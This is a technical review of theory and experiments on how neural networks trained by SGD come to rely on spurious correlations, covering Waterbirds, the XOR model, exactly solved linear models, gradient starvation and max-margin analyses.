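# How neural networks come to rely on spurious correlations: feature learning and phase transitions in SGD training

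## Shortcuts in training data and the terms needed to analyse them

A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that links some property of the input to the correct answer, even though that property is not the reason the answer is correct. Neural networks are models with many adjustable weights, which are trained by gradient descent, a procedure that changes the weights in small steps to reduce the model's error on labelled examples. Networks often come to rely on spurious correlations. A network that does so can perform well on data resembling its training set but fail on data where the correlation no longer holds.

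A spurious feature, or shortcut, is a property that correlates with the label without determining it. The property that does determine the label is called the core feature, or in some papers the "signal" or "invariant feature". Most training examples contain both, so a network could in principle learn either one, or both in some order. The following sections cover theory and experiments on this order and on how fast each feature grows during training.

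### Image backgrounds

Photographs of cows tend to show grass, and photographs of fish tend to show water. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how well a classifier can identify images from such backgrounds. They grouped part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes, and trained networks on versions in which black pixels or tiled background replaced the object. These networks classified roughly 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, even when the test images were ordinary ones with the object present. Xiao and colleagues also kept the object and changed the background. Networks trained on a larger nine-class set were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. For networks trained on all of ImageNet, the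 gap was 6 to 14 points.

Newer models also rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them, including transformers and models trained jointly on images and text. They removed the object from each photograph and filled the gap with plausible scenery. Six representative models still gave the missing object's class as their top prediction 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto other backgrounds, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most dissimilar pairs of object and background than for the most similar. When they placed objects on a neutral background with no scenery, accuracy was only about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. These networks therefore rely mostly on the object and use the background as a partial shortcut.

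In natural photographs, nobody controls how often the background and the object don't match. To control this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. Each image is labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", and in the training set 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the resulting counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water.

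The first and last of these sets make up the majority group, the examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The other 240 images are the minority group, in which it disagrees. The minority share, written λ throughout this report, is the minority group's fraction of the training set. For Waterbirds it is 240/4,795, or about 0.05. A smaller λ means a stronger correlation. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) instead uses λ for the share of examples that agree, so its 0.9 appears below as λ = 0.1.

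Only minority examples show which of the two features a network uses. On a majority example, a network that relies on the bird and a network that relies on the water give the same answer. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, alongside the average. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a pretrained image network reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy after standard training to convergence. Their average hides the failure partly because it weights each group by its share of the training set, so a classifier that got every majority image right and every minority image wrong would still score about 95%.

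Baselines differ between papers, so worst-group figures from different papers may not be comparable. Roder and Schweighofer, who stop training early and do not weight the average in this way, report 93.6% average accuracy and 74.9% worst-group accuracy for standard training on the same dataset. When they removed the 240 minority images, which show birds against mismatched backgrounds and make up about 5% of the training set, worst-group accuracy dropped to 33.4%.

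Training time also affects accuracy on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped their network after a single pass through the data, with the other settings unchanged, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, compared with 60.0% after 300 passes. The network may learn the background before the bird, but two other factors complicate this interpretation. First, more than three quarters of the training images show landbirds, so an undertrained network that favours the more common label will also do badly on waterbirds over land. Second, by the end of training the network classified all its minority training images correctly but still missed 40% of new images from the worst group, so some of the late improvement on the training set came from memorising particular images. The mathematical model described below removes both complications.

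### The network, the loss and the training procedure

Most of the theory concerns a small network with two layers of weights. Take an input x consisting of d numbers. Each of p neurons computes a weighted sum of those numbers, passes the result on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A second layer multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight and averages the results:

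f(x) = (1/p) · Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

Here wⱼ is the vector of input weights of neuron j, and aⱼ is its second-layer weight. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. The direction of wⱼ determines which inputs switch the neuron on, so theorists say a feature "grows" when the part of wⱼ along that feature gets longer.

The margin of an example is its true label times the network's output:

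γ(x) = y · f(x)

It is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the network is more confident. Training tries to make margins large by reducing the logistic loss, which Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, and LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, both write as

ℓ(x) = 2 · log(1 + e^(−γ(x)))

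The factor of 2 is a convenience that makes the slope of the loss exactly 1 in size when the margin is zero, as it roughly is for every example at the start of training. The slope scales each example's effect on the weights. Its size is 2/(1 + e^γ), which is about 1.9 at a margin of −3 and about 0.09 at a margin of +3, so an example that the network already classifies with confidence has little further influence. If a shortcut gives most of the training set a large positive margin, the network largely stops learning from those examples, even about the core feature they also contain.

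Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, lowers this loss step by step. At step t it draws a batch of m examples, averages their losses into Lₜ, computes how that average would change with each weight, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · ∇Lₜ(wₜ)

The second-layer weights follow the same rule. Here η is the learning rate and ∇Lₜ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. In the two papers just named, the gradient is also multiplied by p so that the step for each neuron does not shrink as the network gets wider. Online minibatch SGD uses each example only once, so T steps use m·T examples in total, whereas the training on bird pictures made 300 passes over the same 4,795 images. A network that never sees an example twice cannot gain by memorising it, so if it fails on the minority group, we have to look for the cause in the features it has learned.

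### Learned features, fixed features and end-to-end proofs

Following all the weights of even this small network is difficult, because each neuron's gradient depends on the output of the whole network. A common simplification is to linearise the network. If it is very wide and its initial weights have a suitable scale, the weights barely move during training, so one can replace the network with its linear approximation around those initial weights. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that training then becomes equivalent to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel, and the internal representations stay essentially unchanged. This is the lazy regime. In the opposite case, the rich or feature-learning regime, the internal weights align with particular properties of the input and the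 representation adapts to the task.

The choice between the two matters for shortcuts because it changes how much data the core feature needs. A linearised network can still weight a shortcut too heavily, but it can only recombine features it had at random initialisation. Glasgow studied a case with no shortcut, in which the label depends on the product of two coordinates out of d. Training with the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of d² examples to learn it, while ordinary SGD on a two-layer ReLU network can learn it from d times some power of log d. Roughly, this is because there are d(d−1)/2 pairs of coordinates and fixed random features favour none of them, whereas a network that learns features can concentrate on the right pair. A theory that assumes fixed features would therefore make the core feature harder to learn, and this alone could make it wrong about how the core feature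 competes with the shortcut.

Other analyses keep the nonlinear network but alter the training. Glasgow lists the usual changes: training one layer at a time, switching learning rates between stages, or clipping. These make the algebra tractable but sometimes remove the effect under study. In her own proof, the two layers reinforce each other. Once a neuron begins to align with the useful pair, its second-layer weight grows, which speeds up the growth of its input weights. If the second-layer weights were held at equal size, irrelevant components might grow about as fast as the useful ones.

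An end-to-end analysis makes none of these changes. It starts from random weights, follows both layers under the unmodified training rule, bounds the error of every approximation and ends with a statement about accuracy on new examples. For shortcuts, that statement has to cover the majority and minority groups separately. These analyses are less general, because the proofs exist for very simple networks and data and usually hold only when d is large. LaBonte and Muthukumar give such a proof for a network that learns a shortcut.

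### The XOR model

Their data are lists of d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂

so it is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they are equal. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, and it is the core feature. The third coordinate is the shortcut. It equals the label with probability 1−λ and is its opposite with probability λ, where λ lies between 0 and ½. The remaining d−3 coordinates are coin flips with no bearing on anything. At λ = ½ the third coordinate would be a coin flip as well, and the data would be those of Glasgow.

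| x₁ and x₂ | Label y | x₃ | Group | Share of examples | Share at λ = 0.1 | Answer "x₃" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| differ | +1 | +1 | majority | (1−λ)/2 | 45% | right |
| differ | +1 | −1 | minority | λ/2 | 5% | wrong |
| equal | −1 | −1 | majority | (1−λ)/2 | 45% | right |
| equal | −1 | +1 | minority | λ/2 | 5% | wrong |

Suppose λ = 0.1 and a classifier outputs x₃. Out of 1,000 training examples, it gets about 900 right, all of them in the majority group, and it gets every minority example wrong. Its average accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

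The attraction of x₃ shows up in the correlations. The label and the coordinates all take the values +1 and −1 equally often, so the correlation between two of them is just the average of their product. For the shortcut, that product is +1 with probability 1−λ and −1 with probability λ, which gives

(1−λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ

or 0.8 at λ = 0.1. For the first coordinate, y·x₁ = −x₁²x₂ = −x₂, because x₁² is always 1, and x₂ averages to zero. By the same argument x₂ has no correlation with the label either. Taken singly, the two coordinates that determine the label look exactly like the d−3 that are pure noise. Only their product reveals anything, and it has a correlation of −1. Near the start of training, then, weight on x₃ alone already reduces the average loss, while weight on x₁ helps only in a neuron that also puts weight on x₂.

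Both solutions are within the network's reach. Two neurons suffice for the shortcut, since max(0, x₃) − max(0, −x₃) = x₃. Four suffice for XOR, and LaBonte and Muthukumar write them down:

½ · [max(0, x₁−x₂) + max(0, x₂−x₁) − max(0, x₁+x₂) − max(0, −x₁−x₂)]

This equals +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 when they agree, whatever the value of x₃, and it makes no mistakes in either group. If a network with at least four neurons ends up relying on x₃, the cause must therefore be the path that training took, since lack of capacity and label noise cannot explain it.

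The XOR model is much simpler than real photographs. A background is spread over thousands of pixels and varies from picture to picture, whereas x₃ is a single noiseless bit. In the XOR data, unlike in Waterbirds, the two labels are equally common and the two halves of the minority group are the same size. Qiu and colleagues study a broader family, in which the core and spurious features can be any two balanced Boolean functions of separate coordinates, though they concentrate on parity and staircase functions. The XOR model still keeps the asymmetry that seems to matter most, which is that the spurious feature is easy to learn and usually predicts the label, while the core feature is harder to learn but always predicts it.

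### Two meanings of "phase transition"

Papers on this subject use "phase transition" in two senses. The first is a change during a single training run. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases by how the network's weight on x₃ grows. For a while the weight increases by a roughly constant factor per step, and later, once majority margins are large, it grows more slowly. A phase transition is the change from one growth law to the next. The weight's curve stays smooth throughout, and the boundary between phases lies roughly where one approximation to the gradient stops being accurate and the proof needs another.

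The second is a change between runs that use the same network and training procedure but different values of λ. In the simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar, a network trained at small λ fails on the minority group, while one trained at large enough λ learns XOR. Qiu and colleagues found that strengthening the correlation had little effect on the time needed to learn the core feature until the correlation passed a certain point, after which the time rose steeply. Such a change is best called a threshold in λ, to distinguish it from the phases of a single run. Qiu and colleagues also report that their network eventually fitted the core feature even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time (λ = 0.01), so where a threshold appears to lie may depend on when the experimenter stops training.

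The term "phase transition" comes from physics. As Hong and Hong (2025) explain in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, it originally meant an abrupt change in a quantity describing the whole system (the order parameter) as a control parameter crosses a critical value. The density of water, for example, changes abruptly when it boils. A threshold in λ fits this definition reasonably well, with λ as the control parameter and minority accuracy as the order parameter. A change of growth law over time fits it less well, because no one is varying a control parameter. Hong and Hong also cite a caution by Bahri and colleagues, in a review, that deep learning operates far from thermodynamic equilibrium and that "phase transition" is a metaphor there.

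*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) similarly distinguishes, in a different small network, sudden drops in the loss during SGD training from transitions in the Bayesian posterior (the distribution over weights given the data) as the number of samples grows. The posterior transitions have a precise mathematical definition. The paper gives experimental support for the hypothesis that such transitions underlie the drops seen in training. The shortcut literature uses "phase transition" more loosely, for a change in the rate at which a feature grows or a change in what the network has learned by the end of training.

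## Exactly solved linear models: why a shortcut is learned first

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. It has no internal features to learn, so its training is simple enough to solve exactly. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) solves one such model for the whole course of training.

### Two clusters and one classifier

Their inputs have d coordinates and fall into two clusters, which are equally large in the basic version. The clusters are round Gaussian clouds centred at c and −c, with variance Δ in every direction. Let v be the squared length of c. The label of an input x is the sign of u·x, where u is a fixed unit vector. This rule is the core feature.

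If u leans slightly towards c, most inputs around c have the label +1 and most inputs around −c have the label −1, so cluster membership is a shortcut for predicting the label. The minority group consists of the inputs with the less common label in their cluster.

The classifier outputs ŷ = w·x, and online SGD trains it on the squared loss (y − ŷ)². Each example changes w by (η/d)(y − ŷ)x. Although w may have thousands of entries, the expected loss depends on only three numbers:

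M = w·c, R = w·u, Q = |w|²

M measures how far the classifier has moved along the shortcut direction, R measures how far it has moved along the true rule, and Q is the squared length of w. Each new example changes these order parameters by a small random amount, but Jain and colleagues prove that the randomness averages out as d grows. M, R and Q then follow ordinary differential equations in t, the number of examples divided by d. The solution closely matches their simulations with d = 1,000. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025), which applies the same method to the choice of training schedules, also finds excellent agreement at moderate values of d.

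### The two timescales

The equation for M comes from averaging the update. Each example adds (η/d)(y − ŷ)(x·c) to M. The average of y(x·c) depends only on the data, so it is a constant, A. The average of ŷ(x·c) is (v + Δ)M, because the mean square of the inputs along c is v from the separation of the clusters plus Δ from the spread within them. One unit of t contains d examples, so

dM/dt = η[A − (v + Δ)M]

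Starting from zero, M rises to A/(v + Δ) as 1 − e^(−t/τ_M), with

τ_M = 1/(η(v + Δ))

The same calculation works for R⊥, the overlap of w with the part of the true rule at right angles to c. The clusters are not separated in that direction, so only the spread Δ remains. With another constant B,

dR⊥/dt = η[B − ΔR⊥], and τ_R = 1/(ηΔ)

In both cases the rate is η times the mean square of the inputs along that direction. The shortcut is learned first because the clusters are far apart compared with their width. How reliably the shortcut predicts the label affects A, and therefore the level M reaches, but not the rate. The learning rate cancels out of the ratio τ_R/τ_M = (v + Δ)/Δ, so changing it cannot reverse the order.

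Jain and colleagues illustrate this with v = 16, Δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5. Then τ_M = 1/(0.5 × 16.1) ≈ 0.12 and τ_R = 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20, a ratio of 161. If d is 1,000, these times correspond to about 124 and 20,000 examples. The shortcut gives the right answer for 90% of inputs, so λ = 0.1. With these values and zero initial weights, the equations give the following course of training.

| t | Examples if d = 1,000 | M | R | Cosine of w with c | Cosine of w with u |
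|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.80 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The classifier first points almost exactly along the shortcut and later almost exactly along the true rule, so Jain and colleagues call the effect of the spurious correlation transient. However, M rises to 0.80 and stays there. The cosine between w and c drops only because the rest of w grows.

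The classifier also still misclassifies most of the minority group at the end of training. Its outputs centre on +0.80 in one cluster and −0.80 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.36. An output must be at least 2.2 standard deviations from its cluster's centre to give the label that is unusual there, which happens for about 1.4% of inputs. The minority group makes up 10% of inputs, so the classifier gets at most about 14% of it right. This happens because the squared loss is lowest when the average output in each cluster is close to the average label there, which is ±0.8. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that this reliance can improve predictions on data resembling the training set.

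### Sub-populations and crossing loss curves

Jain and colleagues also use the two clusters to represent sub-populations, such as demographic groups, which may differ in size, variance and labelling rule. They call the classifier biased when its loss is higher on one cluster than on the other. These clusters differ from the majority and minority groups, each of which contains inputs from both clusters.

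Suppose first that both clusters are centred at the origin, so there is no shift to learn. Early in training, the loss falls faster on the cluster with the larger variance. If the two rules are similar, the ratio of the initial speeds is roughly the ratio of the standard deviations. At the end of training, if the learning rate is small, the cluster with the larger product of population share and standard deviation has the advantage.

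In one example, 80% of inputs belong to a cluster with variance 0.1 and 20% to a cluster with variance 1. The loss on the smaller cluster initially falls about three times as fast. But the cluster with the larger product of input share and standard deviation ends up with the lower loss. That product is 0.8 × √0.1 ≈ 0.25 for the larger cluster and 0.2 × √1 = 0.20 for the smaller one, so the two loss curves cross. They cross because w grows during training. For a single cluster with variance Δ, the best value of Q, which measures the length of w, is 2/(πΔ). This is about 0.64 for the smaller cluster and 6.4 for the larger one. Once Q grows past 0.64, the loss on the smaller cluster starts to rise while the loss on the larger one keeps falling.

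When the clusters lie apart, another phase precedes these two. The classifier learns the shift direction in about τ_M, which helps the cluster that is larger and has more lopsided labels. Jain and colleagues show a case with v = 100 and η = 0.03, where τ_M is about 0.33 and τ_R about 167. The clusters hold 75% and 25% of the inputs and have variances 0.1 and 0.5. Positive labels outnumber negative ones in both clusters, so moving w towards one centre helps that cluster and harms the other. The larger cluster has the lower loss at first, then the smaller one does, and finally the larger one again, so measurements taken only at the start and end of training would miss the middle phase. Jain and colleagues also observed the losses cross in some networks trained on images.

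These three phases describe which sub-population has the lower loss, unlike the growth phases of LaBonte and Muthukumar.

### Gradient starvation

In the basic version of Jain and colleagues' model, learning the shortcut does not slow the learning of the core feature, because M does not appear in the equation for R⊥. This result depends on the squared loss. Under cross-entropy, which for two classes is the logistic loss, examples that the shortcut already classifies confidently contribute little further gradient for learning the core feature.

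Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then gave it a formal definition. They linearise the network and decompose its training data into orthogonal features, each with a strength s. Let z₂ be the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces that response:

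dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

They prove this inequality for two weakly coupled features when s₁ is larger than s₂ and training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty gives training a definite end point, so the theorem covers how much of the weaker feature the network ever learns, as well as how slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons on points in the plane. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone could separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

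They also tested a remedy that follows from the theory, called spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the squared outputs, which removes the coupling between features in the linearised equations. They applied it to CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender and blond men make up 0.85% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. For this dataset they used a modified penalty with four tuned settings, so part of the gain may come from the tuning.

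Their experiment with coloured digits gives a better idea of what changes inside the network. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training examples, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test examples. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. On blank images that contained only colour, the decoupled network still followed the colour, but less confidently. It had therefore learned the digit shapes in addition to the colour, as the starvation account predicts. However, the experiment is an imperfect test of starvation because the labels contain 25% noise. Digit shape can predict at most 75% of them, so a classifier would do better on the training data by following colour even if no feature starved another.

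*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026), a later study of transformers, uses "gradient starvation" differently, to mean that high-curvature directions of the loss dominate the gradient. This is closer to the difference between v + Δ and Δ in Jain and colleagues' model, and it can also occur under squared loss.

### Where training ends

When a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest |w| among all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Whether a shortcut remains in this limit therefore depends on whether using it allows a smaller |w|. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses this convergence result to analyse shortcuts and notes that the convergence is slow, with an error that shrinks only as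 1/log t.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case in which the max-margin linear classifier does not use the shortcut. One coordinate equals the label y. The other is the shortcut, which equals By in the majority group and −By in the minority group. With weights a and b on the two coordinates, majority examples have margin a + Bb and minority examples have margin a − Bb. Any nonzero b lowers one of these margins, so the smallest weights that bring both to at least 1 are a = 1 and b = 0. This is true however rare the minority examples are, as long as there is at least one. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for properties of real data that this example lacks.

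They found one difference in the size of the weights needed. On images of handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the |w| required to separate the classes grows with the number of training images. Separating only the minority images by the core feature thus takes much smaller weights than separating all of them. The max-margin classifier can save on weights by using the shortcut for the majority group and a small core component for the minority group. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. If r is the ratio of the two norms, minority over all, then for B = 1 their theorem bounds the shortcut weight b:

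1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

At r = 0.01, b is at least 0.8. As r approaches 1, the upper bound goes to zero and the shortcut disappears.

They call the other cause a statistical skew. It affects even the simple two-coordinate data, because training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples have nearly the same slope, so the average update pushes b upwards in proportion to 1 − 2λ. The minority examples later push back, but by then all the slopes have become small. The exponential loss e^(−γ), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, makes this easy to calculate. The two pushes on b balance when

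(1−λ) · e^(−(a+Bb)) = λ · e^(−(a−Bb)), which gives Bb = ½ · ln((1−λ)/λ)

For λ = 0.1, Bb settles at about 1.1, while a keeps growing roughly as ln t. The shortcut's relative contribution, Bb/a, therefore falls only as 1/ln t, so halving it late in training requires squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds with the same 1/ln t decay for a wider class of data.

One experiment isolated the effect of statistical skew on neural networks by starting with an image set that had equal majority and minority groups, then copying the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copies do not change the geometry of the data, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the copied set still relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the original set, for both digits and CIFAR-10.

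### Memorising the minority group

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives the classifier a core coordinate with a lot of noise, a shortcut coordinate with little noise and N coordinates of pure noise. When N is large, the classifier can use the pure noise to memorise single training examples, and each memorised example adds to |w|². A classifier based on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority group, while one based on the core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all examples, those that the core coordinate does not fit well enough. If λ is small enough, the shortcut requires less memorising.

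The theorem applies when λ is at most 1/2001. Given suitable noise levels and enough noise coordinates, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, which is worse than guessing. Without noise coordinates, and with extra weight on the minority examples, the worst-group error can be below one quarter.

Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern on CelebA, where they again gave the minority groups extra weight. As they widened the network, worst-group error rose from 25.6% to more than 60%, although average error improved. In the linear theory, reweighting does not help an overparameterised classifier because the max-margin solution does not depend on the example weights. Removing majority examples does change it. When they trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the CelebA images, worst-group error was 15.1%.

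Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can rely on the shortcut even when the core feature is noiseless and the model is not very large. They took the same two coordinates as Nagarajan and colleagues, with the core coordinate exactly equal to the label and B = 10, and added 298 noise coordinates. They then trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with λ = 0.1. It fitted every training example, but even after 50,000 passes its accuracy was below 50% on test data with the correlation reversed. Accuracy on new examples was about 90% in the majority group and 30% in the minority group.

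The max-margin classifier again relies on the shortcut because using it requires smaller weights. The shortcut coordinate is ten times as large as the core coordinate, so a small weight on it is enough to fit the majority group. The classifier can then fit the minority group by adding the minority examples' noise vectors to its weights. This raises their margins in proportion to d but changes the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the minority group is small and both B and the number of noise coordinates are large enough. This can hold even with fewer weights than training examples.

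Puli and colleagues also prove that if all training margins are equal and there are fewer weights than examples, the classifier must use the core feature alone. Cross-entropy does not push margins towards equality, because raising any margin always lowers the loss. They therefore propose losses that increase again once a margin passes a threshold.

### Why the shortcut fades in one model and persists in the others

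Squared loss has the property that Puli and colleagues recommend, because when y is ±1, (y − ŷ)² equals (1 − γ)², which is lowest when the margin γ is exactly 1. Minimising it would remove the shortcut entirely on their data, but not on Jain and colleagues' data, because there the label is only the sign of u·x. The size of u·x varies between inputs, so no linear classifier gives them all the same margin, and the squared loss is lowest with some weight left on the shortcut.

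The loss also affects how fast the core feature catches up. In Jain and colleagues' model, the push on the core feature does not weaken as the shortcut grows, so the classifier approaches its final direction exponentially, on the timescale τ_R. Under logistic loss, it converges only logarithmically, so a shortcut that would eventually become negligible can still matter after any realistic amount of training.

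Another difference is that Jain and colleagues use online SGD, which rules out memorisation. In the work of Sagawa and colleagues and of Puli and colleagues, classifiers keep the shortcut because they can fit the noise in particular minority examples. Gradient starvation and statistical skew can still occur under online SGD with logistic loss, the combination LaBonte and Muthukumar use in their proof.

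### The limit of linear models

In all these linear models, a weighted sum of the input coordinates can express the core feature, at least approximately, but no weighted sum can express XOR. In the XOR model, x₁ and x₂ are each uncorrelated with the label, so the linear classifier with the lowest squared loss is (1 − 2λ)x₃. This classifier puts all its weight on the shortcut, x₃, so a linear model trained to minimize this loss gets every minority example wrong however long it trains.

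A linearised network like that of Pezeshki and colleagues can represent XOR, but its features stay fixed during training. We therefore cannot use it to study how neurons learn to respond to the product x₁x₂, or how a growing shortcut affects that learning. LaBonte and Muthukumar find that in a network whose features do change, the shortcut eventually suppresses the core feature.

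## Network analyses that simplify the model or the training

Several analyses of shortcuts keep the network nonlinear but simplify the model or the training in other ways. Some cover only the first steps of training, while others change the activation function, hold the features fixed, or assume that separate groups of neurons already handle the core and spurious features. In most of these analyses the core feature is a single direction in the input, as in the linear models, so they are more useful for understanding how two such features compete than how a network discovers a feature like XOR.

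### Early training as a linear model

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer fully connected network trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. Each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a shortcut vector v_s and Gaussian noise, and the feature vectors are orthogonal. The paper simplifies the analysis using an earlier result by Hu and colleagues, who showed that for some time after random initialisation, a wide network of this kind computes almost the same function as a linear model of its inputs.

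In this phase, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the two classes are balanced and each has its own typical shortcut, the theorem gives growth rates proportional to

core: |v_c|²  shortcut: (1 − 2λ)·|v_s|²

The lengths enter squared because a longer vector moves the weights further and also produces a larger response from those weights. At λ = 0.05, the shortcut grows 0.9 times as fast as the core feature if their vectors are equally long, and 3.6 times as fast if the shortcut's vector is twice as long. Within a class, the core feature contributes equally to the output for every example, so the shortcut pushes the outputs of majority and minority examples apart. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's output nearly separates the two groups at this stage, and base a debiasing method on this result.

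Their other theorem covers the linear model after it has converged. It compares the noise-to-signal ratios of the core feature, R_c, and the shortcut, R_s, where each ratio is the standard deviation of the noise along the feature divided by the feature's length. For majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output, plus small error terms. The core feature therefore contributes very little if the shortcut is much less noisy.

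Ordinary least squares shows why. Suppose that there are no minority examples, so that both features always agree with the label apart from their noise. With weights a on the core feature and b on the shortcut, both scaled to unit length, the average squared error is

(1 − a − b)² + a²R_c² + b²R_s²

Either feature can reduce the first term, but weight on the noisier one adds more to the rest of the loss. For R_c = 0.5 and R_s = 0.1, the best weights are a ≈ 0.04 and b ≈ 0.95.

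This result depends on the theorem's assumption that the minority examples' share of the training set shrinks towards zero as the set grows. Fixing λ at 0.05 in the least-squares problem instead gives best weights of a ≈ 0.44 and b ≈ 0.50. The linear model then still misclassifies more than half of the minority group, but it uses the core feature almost as much as the shortcut. The theorem therefore explains the extreme case better than it explains a dataset like Waterbirds. It also does not cover what happens once the network stops behaving like a linear model, which is when it could start to learn a feature such as XOR.

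### A convolutional network with cubic neurons

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, keep the network nonlinear throughout. Each input has three patches in any order: the core vector times the label, with strength β_c; the shortcut vector times the spurious attribute, with strength β_s; and noise. A two-layer convolutional network applies the same neurons to every patch and sums the results. They train it by gradient descent on the logistic loss, using the full training set at each step.

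Deng and colleagues simplify the network by replacing the ReLU with the cube, z³, and by training only the first layer. The slope of z³ is 3z², so a neuron's alignment s with a feature grows as

sₜ₊₁ ≈ sₜ + ηA·sₜ²

where A is proportional to β_s³(1 − 2λ) for the shortcut and to β_c³ for the core feature. Starting from s₀, the alignment follows roughly s₀/(1 − ηA·s₀·t). It hardly changes for a long time and then shoots up, and the feature with the larger A does so first.

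If β_s is twice β_c, λ = 0.05 and a neuron starts equally aligned with both features, then A is 7.2 times as large for the shortcut as for the core feature. By the time the shortcut alignment has grown a hundredfold, the core alignment has grown by only 16%. According to the theorem, some neuron has learned the shortcut after a number of steps of order 1/(ηβ_s³σ₀), ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. The core alignments are then still of the same order as at initialisation. At this point the network predicts the spurious attribute, so its average accuracy is 1 − λ and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

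The cubic activation exaggerates the shortcut's lead over the core feature. In a ReLU network with two trained layers, the alignment initially grows by a roughly constant factor per step. With the same ratio of 7.2 between the rates, the core alignment would have grown by 90% instead of 16%. The theorem also covers training only until the network has learned the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is zero at that point but may not be at the end of training.

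If β_c exceeds β_s, the network instead learns the core feature first, even when the groups are unequal. If the groups are equal, the gradient along the shortcut is zero from the start, so Deng and colleagues propose a training method that begins with a balanced subset.

### Fixed kernels: availability and predictivity

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar condition for a linearised network, which keeps its features fixed. They assume that the output is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part with no weights in common. They further assume that the neural tangent kernel of each part has the simplest possible form: the similarity of two inputs is β^c if their labels agree and −β^c if they differ, and likewise β^s and −β^s for the spurious attribute. Under logistic loss, and with outputs that average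 zero at initialisation, the expected margins start to change at the rates

majority: ½[β^c + β^s(1 − 2λ)]  minority: ½[β^c − β^s(1 − 2λ)]

If β^s(1 − 2λ) is larger than β^c, minority margins become negative at first. By the theorem, the loss is above its initial value on the minority group and below it on the majority group for some interval after the start. The theorem doesn't give the length of this interval.

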